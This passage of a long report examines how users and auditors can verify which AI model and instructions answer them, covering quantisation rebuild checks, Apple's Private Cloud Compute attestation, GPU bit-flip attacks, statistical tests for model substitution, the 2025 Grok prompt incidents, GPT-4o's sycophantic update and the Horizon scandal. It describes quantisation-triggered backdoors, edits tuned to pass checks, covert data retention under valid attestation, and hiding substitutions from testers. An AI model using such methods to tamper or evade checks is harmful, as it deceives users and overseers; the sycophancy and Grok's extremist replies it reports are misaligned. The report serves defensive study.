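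### Why a statistical test is not enough

If an exact rebuild is impossible, a checker could accept small differences and reject larger ones. Liu and Tsai tried this on a four-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters. An honest rebuild with different rounding changed about 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Moving a randomly chosen weight's code up or down by one typically changed the weight about 20 times as much. A test that counts the larger changes can therefore detect random tampering that affects enough weights.

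A check can miss about 200,000 altered weights when it compares two known environments, and about two million when it has to allow for the range of environments that Liu and Tsai used to set their threshold.

Carefully chosen edits can do more damage with less change. In Liu and Tsai's trials, targeted edits changed the model's next word on two of three simple prompts and still passed every statistical test. One edit made the model give "hot" as the opposite of hot. An exact rebuild would have caught it, which is why Liu and Tsai rely on that method. Their result also counts against Sharif's draft proposal to the IETF, which would record how much error to tolerate in each layer of a model.

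### What a signed manifest would have to contain

Liu and Tsai want whoever quantises a model to sign a manifest that fixes how they made it, as well as the file hashes that an OMS manifest lists. For a GGUF file, this would have to include:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the precision of every tensor
- the hash of the importance matrix, if there is one
- the software release, compiler, processor type and rounding setting
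- the tokenizer, the chat template and the other contents of the file besides the weights

The publisher would also have to keep the full-precision weights and the importance matrix available, since nobody can rebuild a model from hashes alone. Independent rebuilders would follow the manifest and record in an append-only log whether they got the same file. Users could then look up the result instead of rebuilding the file themselves. If the same settings always produce the same file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a file that doesn't match its manifest. But someone has to volunteer, which seems much more likely for popular models than for obscure ones.

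The full-precision GGUF copy is another possible weak point, because the person who quantises the model usually makes this copy too. Rebuilding the quantised file from it does not show that the copy matches the developer's signed weights. For one model, Liu and Tsai converted the developer's files themselves and got a file identical to the published copy, so in at least some cases a checker can trace a quantised model back to the developer's files.

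Some other quantisation methods run on graphics processors and may not give identical results each time. For these, Liu and Tsai suggest hardware attestation.

A model can be unsafe even if its manifest is complete and its rebuild is perfect. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it to GGUF. Because the fault is already in the original weights, the person who quantises them may be honest and every rebuild will match. Testing the original model may not reveal the problem, so someone has to test the quantised version as well. Researchers are developing repairs for such models, including *ReQOR* (2026), but a repair that changes the weights also changes the hash, so the manifest would have to list it as a further step.

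Similarly, the manifest shows which importance matrix the publisher used, but not whether they designed it to make the model worse in some particular way. A checker could find nothing wrong with the sample text but still could not confirm that the matrix came from it, since Liu and Tsai's own attempt to recompute a matrix did not match exactly.

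## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute proves which software answers a request

People who use a model over the internet have no files to hash, and the company could send them any hash it liked. Evidence about the software on a remote server has to come from that server, which is the machine the user doubts.

Attestation is a partial solution. A protected part of the server's hardware signs a statement identifying the software the server has loaded, using a key that the software cannot copy. Since 2024 Apple has used attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

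### From secure boot to a signed statement

Attestation usually works in four steps:

1. **Secure boot.** When the server starts, code built into the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and so on up to the program that runs the model.
2. **Measurement.** The server hashes each piece as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
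3. **Statement.** The protected hardware signs the measurement together with a public key for encrypting requests. It keeps the matching private key to itself.
4. **Check.** The user's device confirms that the hardware has a certificate from its maker, that the signature is valid, and that the measurement is one it accepts. Only then does it encrypt the request and send it.

The statement has to include the encryption key. Otherwise an impostor could get a genuine statement from an honest server, pass it on to the user's phone, and read the request that the phone sends. With the key included, the impostor still receives the request but cannot decrypt it.

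Verifying a server that runs a model on a GPU requires evidence about both the GPU and the main processor. Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, combines statements from the two in its Model Vault Encrypted service. The statements also confirm that debugging is switched off, because an operator with debugging tools could alter a program's memory even when its measurement is correct.

### How Apple's devices decide what to accept

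A device can check a server's measurement only if it knows which measurements to accept. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public append-only log of the measurements of all the code that runs on PCC, similar to the logs used for website certificates. A phone encrypts its request only to servers whose measurements match a release in the log. Apple also publishes the software image of every release, so researchers can inspect the software that each measurement identifies.

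With PCC, the user's device rejects any server whose software is missing from the log, a check that most conversation logs lack. The table shows what the device can and cannot detect.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| An intruder changes the server's software | The measurement matches no release in the log, so the phone sends nothing |
| An impostor passes on a genuine server's statement | The impostor cannot decrypt the request |
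| Apple logs a release that contains a harmful change | The phone sends the request as usual |

Only people who inspect the published image can catch a harmful release. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its image, or until the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. A harmful release could answer requests for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple could not then substitute a harmless image, because it would not match the logged measurement.

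PCC's privacy measures also make it harder to single out one user. Another company runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address, and the credentials that admit a request do not identify the sender. The system that assigns servers therefore can't link a request to a particular user. To give one journalist altered answers, Apple would have to alter them for many other people too, which someone would be more likely to notice.

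Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency and running a release on a Mac. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how real Apple devices use the service. The devices followed the published protocol, with some deviations in how they used credentials. However, Apple's builds are not reproducible, so nobody outside the company can confirm that its released source code matches the programs it runs.

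In the published source code, the server checks the signature on a credential that comes with each request. But when Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros, the server still accepted the request. A researcher who had only read the source code would have believed that the signature check was working. They could also use a "one-time" token two to five times. These faults affect who can use PCC but would not let anyone alter an answer.

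### Whether the log covers the weights

According to Apple, model files on a PCC server get the same integrity protection as code. The same mechanism protects the system files on a Mac, where the computer checks data against a signed tree of hashes. If an intruder edited the weights on a server's disk, the edited weights should therefore fail this check.

Apple commits to logging the measurements of all code, but it makes no equally clear promise about model weights. Its research tools run on "demonstration models", so outsiders cannot examine the model that answers real requests either. The weights are protected from tampering on the server, but users cannot rely on the log as a public record of which weights Apple used on a particular day.

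Apple could add that record with very little effort or risk, because a single hash would be enough and would reveal nothing useful about the weights. Microsoft already does something similar. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential AI service publishes a policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, which together make up nearly the whole deployment.

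Google and WhatsApp have built services similar to Apple's. Google's Private AI Compute also combines attestation with a log and a relay that hides users' addresses. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, and its review is useful evidence about the version it examined but not about later releases. WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025, can summarise a user's messages without letting Meta read them. The app compares the server's measurement with a ledger that another company keeps. This seems better than Apple's arrangement in one respect, because Meta cannot rewrite the ledger on its own.

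### Two programs that pass the same checks

An accepted measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with two small servers that each resized a photograph and returned it. One kept nothing, while the other secretly stored information about the photograph. A client accepted a server only if its attestation was valid and its program was in the test's log, and both programs were in the log.

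Both servers passed every check on 27 photographs and returned identical files. The client rejected the dishonest program once Husain and Nguyen removed it from the log, so the checks were working.

The dishonest server stored a gradient, which is a list of numbers that says how to adjust a model's weights during training. A gradient sounds like an abstract summary, but in some models it contains the whole input. A simple artificial neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a further number b, called the bias. If L is the model's error, then

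∂L/∂wᵢ = (∂L/∂b) × xᵢ

and anyone who has both gradients can divide one by the other to get xᵢ. Suppose three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the gradient for the bias is 0.1. The gradients for the weights are then 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and dividing them by 0.1 gives back the pixels.

Husain and Nguyen recovered every photograph almost perfectly, at the reduced size of 64 by 64 pixels that their model used. The stored gradient took up about 48 kilobytes, the same as the reduced photograph at three colour values per pixel and four bytes per value, so the server had in effect kept a copy.

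They did not test Apple's servers, and they do not claim that Apple stores or learns from users' data. A researcher who examined the dishonest program could probably have found the extra code. A logged release that changed what the system said about one medicine would also pass attestation, but if the change were in the weights, nobody could find it by reading the code.

Husain and Nguyen therefore want independent reviewers to examine the weights and settings as well as the code. They also want strict limits on what a PCC program can store or send out. These limits are easier to check than everything a program might do, but they protect privacy and would do nothing about an altered answer.

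### A service that keeps no conversations

PCC deletes a request after returning the reply. Each server also encrypts its data storage with random keys that it replaces whenever it restarts. Replacing the keys crypto-erases the whole server at once, making anything left on the disk unreadable.

Apple keeps no copy of PCC conversations, so nobody can secretly edit them on its servers or demand 20 million of them from it in a lawsuit. The drawback is that PCC offers no later proof of what it said. If it summarises a doctor's email and leaves out the word "not", the user has only the summary on their own device, which they could have edited, and Apple can't confirm or contradict it.

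The rule against keeping data is less simple to apply to longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, captured a table of contents for Apple's security guide that lists a "Multi-Turn Agent" with "bounded cross-request state". A conversation needs some memory while it lasts, but the user can't rely on that memory as a record later.

A service can provide proof without keeping a record, as Apple already does for photographs. In Apple Reference Image, announced in September 2026, the camera signs the raw image. PCC checks that signature, turns the raw data into an ordinary picture, and obtains a signature on the result. The user keeps the signed picture and can show it to anyone.

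PCC could give users a similar receipt for an answer. The attested server would sign

H(Q ∥ A ∥ m ∥ t)

where Q is the question, A is the answer, m is the measurement of the software and t is the time. It would send the signature to the phone and delete its own copy as usual. The user would also have to save the server's attestation, because otherwise a court could not tell whose key had signed the receipt.

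Provided that m covered the weights, this would fill a gap in Xing and colleagues' signed transcripts, where the company can enter any model name it likes. It would also bring back the deniability problem, so users should be able to choose whether to receive a receipt.

### Who controls the hardware keys

The user's phone accepts a server because the server's hardware has a valid certificate. In Apple's own data centres, Apple designs the chips, issues the certificates, writes the software, runs the log and makes the phone that checks them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment written soon after Apple announced the service, warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple certified a key that was not inside protected hardware, it could use that key to sign any measurement.

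Apple has an outside observer monitor the checks on new servers before it certifies their keys. Ernst & Young also examined Apple's claims about how it controlled the setup of PCC in the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *SOC 3* (2026). These measures make a secret fake server harder to arrange, because more people would have to cooperate or fail to notice. But a phone cannot check this kind of evidence about an organisation's conduct.

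Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the computing service. Attestation is most convincing when these are different parties and someone else makes the hardware. For example, a hospital might use attestation to check a cloud company that cannot forge Intel's signature. With the original PCC, users have to rely on Apple as the model owner, the service provider and the hardware maker.

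In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the new servers, which use Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation depends on keys from at least two independent companies, so stealing one company's key is not enough to forge it. An append-only ledger also lists all the Google hardware in the service. Apple still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

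Relying on more companies also means relying on more firmware, the low-level software inside each chip. Census Labs found that the main steps of Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation worked as expected, but that outsiders could not verify some of the firmware that everything else depended on. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises users to adopt this kind of technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the costs, and to allow for the risks that remain.

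An attacker with physical access to a server is a further risk. In an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted attestation keys from Intel's hardware. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement about the software running on a different machine.

Apple assumes that someone with enough skill could defeat some of the protections on an individual PCC server. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, which has a switch to detect tampering. Each phone encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, so one compromised machine can read only a small share of requests. This limits the damage to privacy, but users whose requests reach that machine could still receive altered answers.

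### One changed bit in a GPU's memory

A measurement describes software at the moment it loads. If someone changes the weights in memory afterwards, the attestation stays valid and the file on disk still has the right hash.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker who shares an NVIDIA GPU with someone else can change data that the attacker has no permission to touch. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to one part of a memory chip disturbs the electrical charge in the cells next to it and can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse.

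In an image-recognition model called ResNet50, changing one bit reduced accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Four other models failed just as badly. One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit weight has a few bits for its exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and others for its exact value. If the highest exponent bit of the weight 0.5 changes from 0 to 1, the weight becomes

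0.5 × 2¹⁶ = 32,768

and this one enormous number swamps the rest of the calculation. If the lowest of the other bits changes instead, 0.5 becomes about 0.5005. When Lin and colleagues changed bits of this less important kind, the models' accuracy hardly moved.

In tests, the attack could change only eight bits on an A6000 GPU and none on two other models. It also required the victim's data to be in the same part of memory as the attacker's and error correction to be switched off. Services like PCC are less exposed because NVIDIA's confidential computing mode gives a whole GPU to one customer.

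NVIDIA's main remedy is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single changed bit. The A6000 has this feature, but it is off by default. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed AI applications by 3% to 10%, and it uses about 6.5% of the memory. That slowdown and memory use are reasonable for a model that many people rely on.

Error correction may no longer be enough, however. The hardware can repair one wrong bit in a small group, but it can fail when several bits in the same group are wrong. *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack that changes up to 23,500 times as many bits as earlier attacks on GPUs, and concludes that error correction does not make GPUs secure.

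A company can also hash the weights again while they are in the GPU's memory, using fast methods like the one Gan and Ghodsi tested. If it did this every hour, an attacker's change could go undetected for up to an hour. A handful of test questions would reveal damage as severe as GPUHammer's sooner, because the model would get almost all of them wrong. Other researchers have planted a backdoor by changing a few bits, which ordinary questions would probably not reveal.

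### What users of ordinary chatbots can test

Most chatbots offer their users no attestation. A user who suspects that the company has switched models can only study the chatbot's answers. The user has to compare many of them, because the wording is partly random and a single answer can change even when the model hasn't.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 times to name a colour, and it answers "blue" 60 times. Six months later, it answers "blue" 45 times out of 100. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between two such results varies by chance, is

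√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

The observed difference of 0.15 is about twice that. An unchanged model would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, so the result suggests that the model changed but doesn't establish it. If the user had asked 400 times on each occasion and got the same proportions, an unchanged model would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 tests.

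In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a more sophisticated version of this method to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some of the differences may have come from quantisation or other ways of saving money, but customers had no easy way to know about them.

That comparison was possible because anyone can download Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights of their main models, so a user can learn only whether the service has changed since an earlier test. Dittmar and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind on PCC, repeating selected requests between December 2025 and March 2026. They got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January.

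A company that wanted to avoid detection could send only some requests to a cheaper model. In the example above, diverting one request in ten would lower the share of "blue" answers from 60% to 58.5%. The user would then need about 10,000 answers on each occasion to get evidence as strong as the original 100. The company could also recognise common test questions and always send those to the better model.

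In 2025, Will Cai and colleagues compared such methods and found that tests based only on text often fail to detect small or deliberately hidden substitutions. Tests work better when the service also reveals the probability of each word, but many services don't.

Usage limits protect a company from abuse, but they also make it harder for customers to check what they are getting. On PCC, Dittmar and colleagues could make about 1,000 requests a day with one credential, and as few as 400 in a row could get it suspended for a month or two, so they had to collect credentials from several devices in their laboratory. Companies could exempt registered auditors, but the companies would then know which requests were tests.

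Testing is therefore more practical for a consumer group or a university than for one person. It also cannot establish what a chatbot said in a particular conversation, so the user still needs a record. Even a clear result shows only that the answers have changed. The company may have replaced the weights, compressed them, or rewritten only the system prompt.

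## The Grok incidents of 2025 and the limits of change control

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an employee who can edit it can change a chatbot's answers to everyone within minutes. Change control is supposed to prevent anyone from doing this alone. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made three changes to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok, that it soon had to reverse. Outsiders noticed quickly because Grok replies publicly to posts on Musk's social network, X.

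### The steps of a controlled change

Suppose an engineer wants to add one line to a chatbot's system prompt. Under full change control, the line goes through six steps:

1. **Proposal.** The engineer submits the exact new text and a reason for it. The live prompt stays as it is.
2. **Review.** A second person reads the change and approves or rejects it.
3. **Signed build.** An automated system combines the approved prompt with the weights and the serving software, hashes the result and signs the hash.
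4. **Release gate.** The servers refuse to load anything that lacks a valid signature and a recorded approval.
5. **Log entry.** An append-only log records who proposed the change, who approved it, the hash and the time.
6. **Way back.** The company keeps the previous version ready and has practised returning to it.

The hash in the signed build could be

d = H(w ∥ p ∥ s ∥ n)

where w is the hash of the weights, p is the full text of the system prompt, s is the hash of the serving software and n is a version number. Any edit to the prompt after the build makes the signature invalid. The version number stops anyone from quietly reinstalling an old version with a known fault, provided that the gate rejects lower numbers. To go back from version 15 to version 14 on purpose, the company releases the contents of version 14 again as version 16.

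| Misuse or mistake | Step that stops or limits it |
|---|---|
| An employee writes a biased instruction | Review |
| An employee edits the live prompt directly | Release gate |
| Someone swaps the text after approval | Signed build and release gate |
| An employee denies having made a change | Log entry |
| An approved change turns out to be harmful | Way back |
| Managers order a harmful change and everyone approves it | None |

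Review works only if the release gate enforces it. If the servers will load an unapproved prompt, anyone with access can ignore the rule that a colleague must approve it.

Companies also need a way to act quickly when a chatbot starts giving dangerous answers in the middle of the night, and many let a few people skip the review in an emergency. Because this shortcut is clearly open to misuse, using it should immediately alert other staff and trigger a review the next day.

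### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025 users of X noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, who said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" because they thought it would help. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Nolan describes the block as brief but gives no exact duration.

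According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. That could mean they read the line and let it through, or that they never saw it before it went live. If they never saw it, xAI had no working release gate. A gate is meant to catch changes by people like a new employee who doesn't know the company's habits, so blaming the employee's grasp of the culture explains little.

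Users could find the instruction because xAI did not hide Grok's prompt. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should", and said he was glad xAI was keeping the prompts open. Openness did expose the instruction, but only after it had reached the public. A reviewer could have caught it before release by reading one sentence.

Removing the line did not bring Grok's old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests from April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output in some other way. A few tests aren't enough to establish that, because answers vary and Grok draws on changing web results. A published prompt covers only one part of the deployment, and Babuschkin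 replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about the other parts too.

### May 2025: the change that xAI called unauthorised

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim that Musk has promoted, in conversations about baseball, video games and a streaming service. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document this.

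Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" She got an answer about attacks on white farmers. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had written the response into its instructions.

xAI's statement supported her conclusion. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces it in full. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted that someone had "circumvented" the existing review. The missing step was therefore the release gate, because a server that refuses unapproved prompts leaves no way around the review.

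VentureBeat also notes that xAI gave no names or technical detail, so outsiders don't know whether dozens of engineers could have made the change or only a few administrators. Many people suspected Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok has often contradicted his views on subjects such as immigration, which is slight evidence against the idea that he dictates its answers. A log entry naming the proposer and the approver, available to an independent investigator, could have settled the question.

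The bad replies stopped within hours, but xAI took nearly two days to explain them. By then many had disappeared from X. The company had good reason to take down inflammatory posts, but deleting them left the public with only screenshots as evidence. If xAI had anchored a hash of each reply with an outsider, reporters who had saved the exact text could have proved it was genuine.

In the same statement, xAI promised to:

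- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review "every prompt change"
- add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review
- set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock

### July 2025: old instructions in new code

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time outsiders could read a published prompt. PolitiFact reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), one new line encouraged Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if it had good evidence for them. xAI removed the line on Tuesday 8 July, the day of the worst posts, and many people assumed the line had caused them.

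Late that Friday xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said an update to code "upstream" of the bot had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI's engineers ran experiments and blamed three of the instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines together led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread.

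Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, checked xAI's explanation against its published prompts in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). He found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in their history. Before xAI gave its explanation, he had guessed that lines in the published prompts were responsible for Grok's behavior. Anyone relying on the public record would have made the same guess, because xAI had never published the instructions it later blamed.

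xAI did not call the July update unauthorised, and its explanation mentions nobody evading a review. The reviewers may have approved a piece of code without seeing the text that it would send to the model. Software often assembles a system prompt from several pieces just before each answer, so a person who reviews one piece may never see the whole.

For this reason, p in the formula above has to be the assembled prompt that the model receives. At 11 p.m. on 7 July, a hash of that prompt would have changed even though the published file did not. A reviewer could then have asked why a code update had altered Grok's instructions. Testing the assembled prompt on a few hostile threads before release would also have helped, since those were the conversations where it failed.

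The instructions may not be the whole explanation. In its statement, reproduced on a personal web page, *Groks instructies*, xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. But Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it credulous to blame a system prompt, because a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism. xAI's experiments are evidence that the old instructions mattered, although outsiders have not seen the results. Bicking could still be right that a better-trained model would have resisted them, and controlling prompts would not fix poor training.

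In May Grok had cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification for that too. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) complains about this explanation and finds "clear and significant gaps" in the company's review before release. The finding seems fair, since an unauthorised change can reach the public only if the release gate is missing or broken.

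### Whether xAI kept its promises

For several months xAI published changes to Grok's instructions. Users had found that Grok 4, which xAI released the day after the antisemitic posts, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In mid-July xAI published a new instruction to rely on "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

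That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released its prompts in full. It found no comparable disclosure at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese companies. Anthropic published the prompts for its own apps and logged changes to them, but left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

xAI then seems to have stopped. On xAI's GitHub page, the collection of Grok prompts was last updated on 18 November 2025, while others on the same page have updates as recent as 10 September 2026. Over those ten months the company moved on to new models, and by August 2026 xAI was offering Grok 4.6 through several other companies' services. It is hard to believe that it never changed a prompt along the way.

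| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish every prompt change (May 2025) | The instructions that xAI blamed in July were missing, and updates stopped in November 2025 |
| Prevent changes without review (May 2025) | Outsiders cannot check this |
| Monitor answers around the clock (May 2025) | xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m. |
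| Publish the new prompt for the bot on X (July 2025) | A prompt for the bot was public by November 2025 |

The prompts xAI has published on GitHub are well protected against later rewriting. Git, the software behind GitHub, keeps the history of versions as a hash chain. Users have also made about 500 copies of the collection on GitHub, and comparison with many of these would reveal a change to an old version. But the chain protects only what xAI chose to publish, and it can't show whether Grok was running the same text.

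Willison suggested that xAI update the collection automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate". Staff could then no longer forget to publish a change, and if the updates covered the assembled prompt, they would have revealed July's old instructions at once. xAI could still switch the updates off, and users could rule that out only if the server proved which prompt it had loaded, as with attestation.

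A regulator may see more than the public does. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to include the system prompt in a report to the AI Office on each model. xAI signed that chapter in 2025. However, the prompt in the report could be out of date as soon as an employee adds a line.

### An approved update that OpenAI withdrew

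OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a change passes through every step. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed the update before releasing it. OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, checked its safety, and had experienced staff talk to it. It then gave the update to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the update. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

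None of OpenAI's tests that could block a release measured flattery. The comparison between groups of users could not make up for this, because people tend to like being flattered, so a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI's update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had limited flattery. A reviewer who approved the changes one at a time could have missed this, much as a reviewer at xAI could have approved the July code without seeing the assembled prompt.

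By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the bad version for three or four days, much longer than either the May or the July version of Grok was live. The rollback worked, but people had to notice the problem first. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not announced it in advance, and it explained too little about the changes in its release notes.

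A valid signature on this release would have shown that the update had gone through OpenAI's process, but that process had led to a bad decision. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when its metrics are good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. Unlike a signature, these changes improve the judgement of the people who approve an update.

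### Approving changes to weights

A reviewer can spot a biased line in a system prompt by reading it, but cannot detect bias by reading a model's weights. To approve new weights, the reviewer therefore has to check the training data, the training code and the test results, and confirm that the finished weights have the same hash as the version the company tested.

AI companies' public commitments address theft more than this kind of tampering. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its list of more than 100 controls included two-party authorisation for access to model weights and stricter change management. These were aimed mainly at attackers trying to extract the weights, and Anthropic did not require the controls to withstand sophisticated insiders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework likewise bases its security levels on the risk of someone stealing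 the weights.

Some defences against theft do nothing about tampering. A company might limit how fast data can leave its network. At ten megabits per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 800,000 seconds

or just over nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. An insider who replaces the weights with a poisoned version sends nothing out, so the limit has no effect.

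Requiring two people to approve access helps with both problems, as long as it covers writing as well as reading. Engineers write new weights constantly during training, so approving every snapshot would be impractical. The company has to protect the training job itself and require a second approval before the result goes any further.

OpenAI described something close to this in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company can stop a model at either review, but the reviews mainly assess whether the model is safe, and an insider's hidden change could get through if the tests don't reveal it. To catch a swap after the review, the servers would also have to check the weights they load against the approved hash, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

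Two approvals are useful only if the approvers are independent. A manager who can dismiss the reviewer can probably get a change approved. Similarly, if one AI agent proposes a change and another copy of the same model reviews it, a flaw in the model could affect both. For the weights of a major model, at least one approver should be a person who does not report to whoever proposed the change.

### When the customer distrusts the developer

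All these controls leave the developer in charge of its own model, and a customer may see that as the risk. On 25 September 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

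The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Anthropic contests the designation, and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

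The court's reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since a developer that can fix its model can also alter it. Having that ability does not mean Anthropic would misuse it, and wanting to limit how a customer uses a model is not evidence of a plan to tamper with it. But Anthropic's internal approvals offer little reassurance to a customer worried about tampering, because Anthropic chooses the approvers.

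The customer could instead run its own release gate, keeping the weights on its own servers and loading a new version only if both the developer and the customer had signed the hash. The developer could then not change the model without the customer's approval. This would not protect the customer from a fault that was in the weights from the start. Urgent repairs would also have to wait for the customer's signature. If a model had a fault like the one in GPT-4o, the customer's staff might still be using the faulty version after the developer had fixed it for everyone else.

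## The Post Office Horizon case and people who must dispute records they do not hold

A large customer can sometimes insist on approving changes to a system it depends on, but an individual usually can't. If the operator's records contradict an individual's account, a court may believe the records. This happened to hundreds of people who ran post offices in Britain. The Post Office held the computer system and the records, and employed or hired everyone who understood them.

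### What the High Court found about Horizon

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than a branch had, the Post Office usually expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many who couldn't explain it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting based on Horizon data.

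In December 2019 the High Court (2019) ruled on a claim by 555 subpostmasters. It found that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Bugs in that version and in its replacement had made accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the Post Office had for years answered complaints by saying that Horizon was robust.

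The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which they occurred. One takes its name from the Scottish village of Dalmellington. A branch there received £8,000 in cash, but the screen for confirming it stayed open. The user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the money four times. The branch then seemed to be missing

(4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000

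which had never existed.

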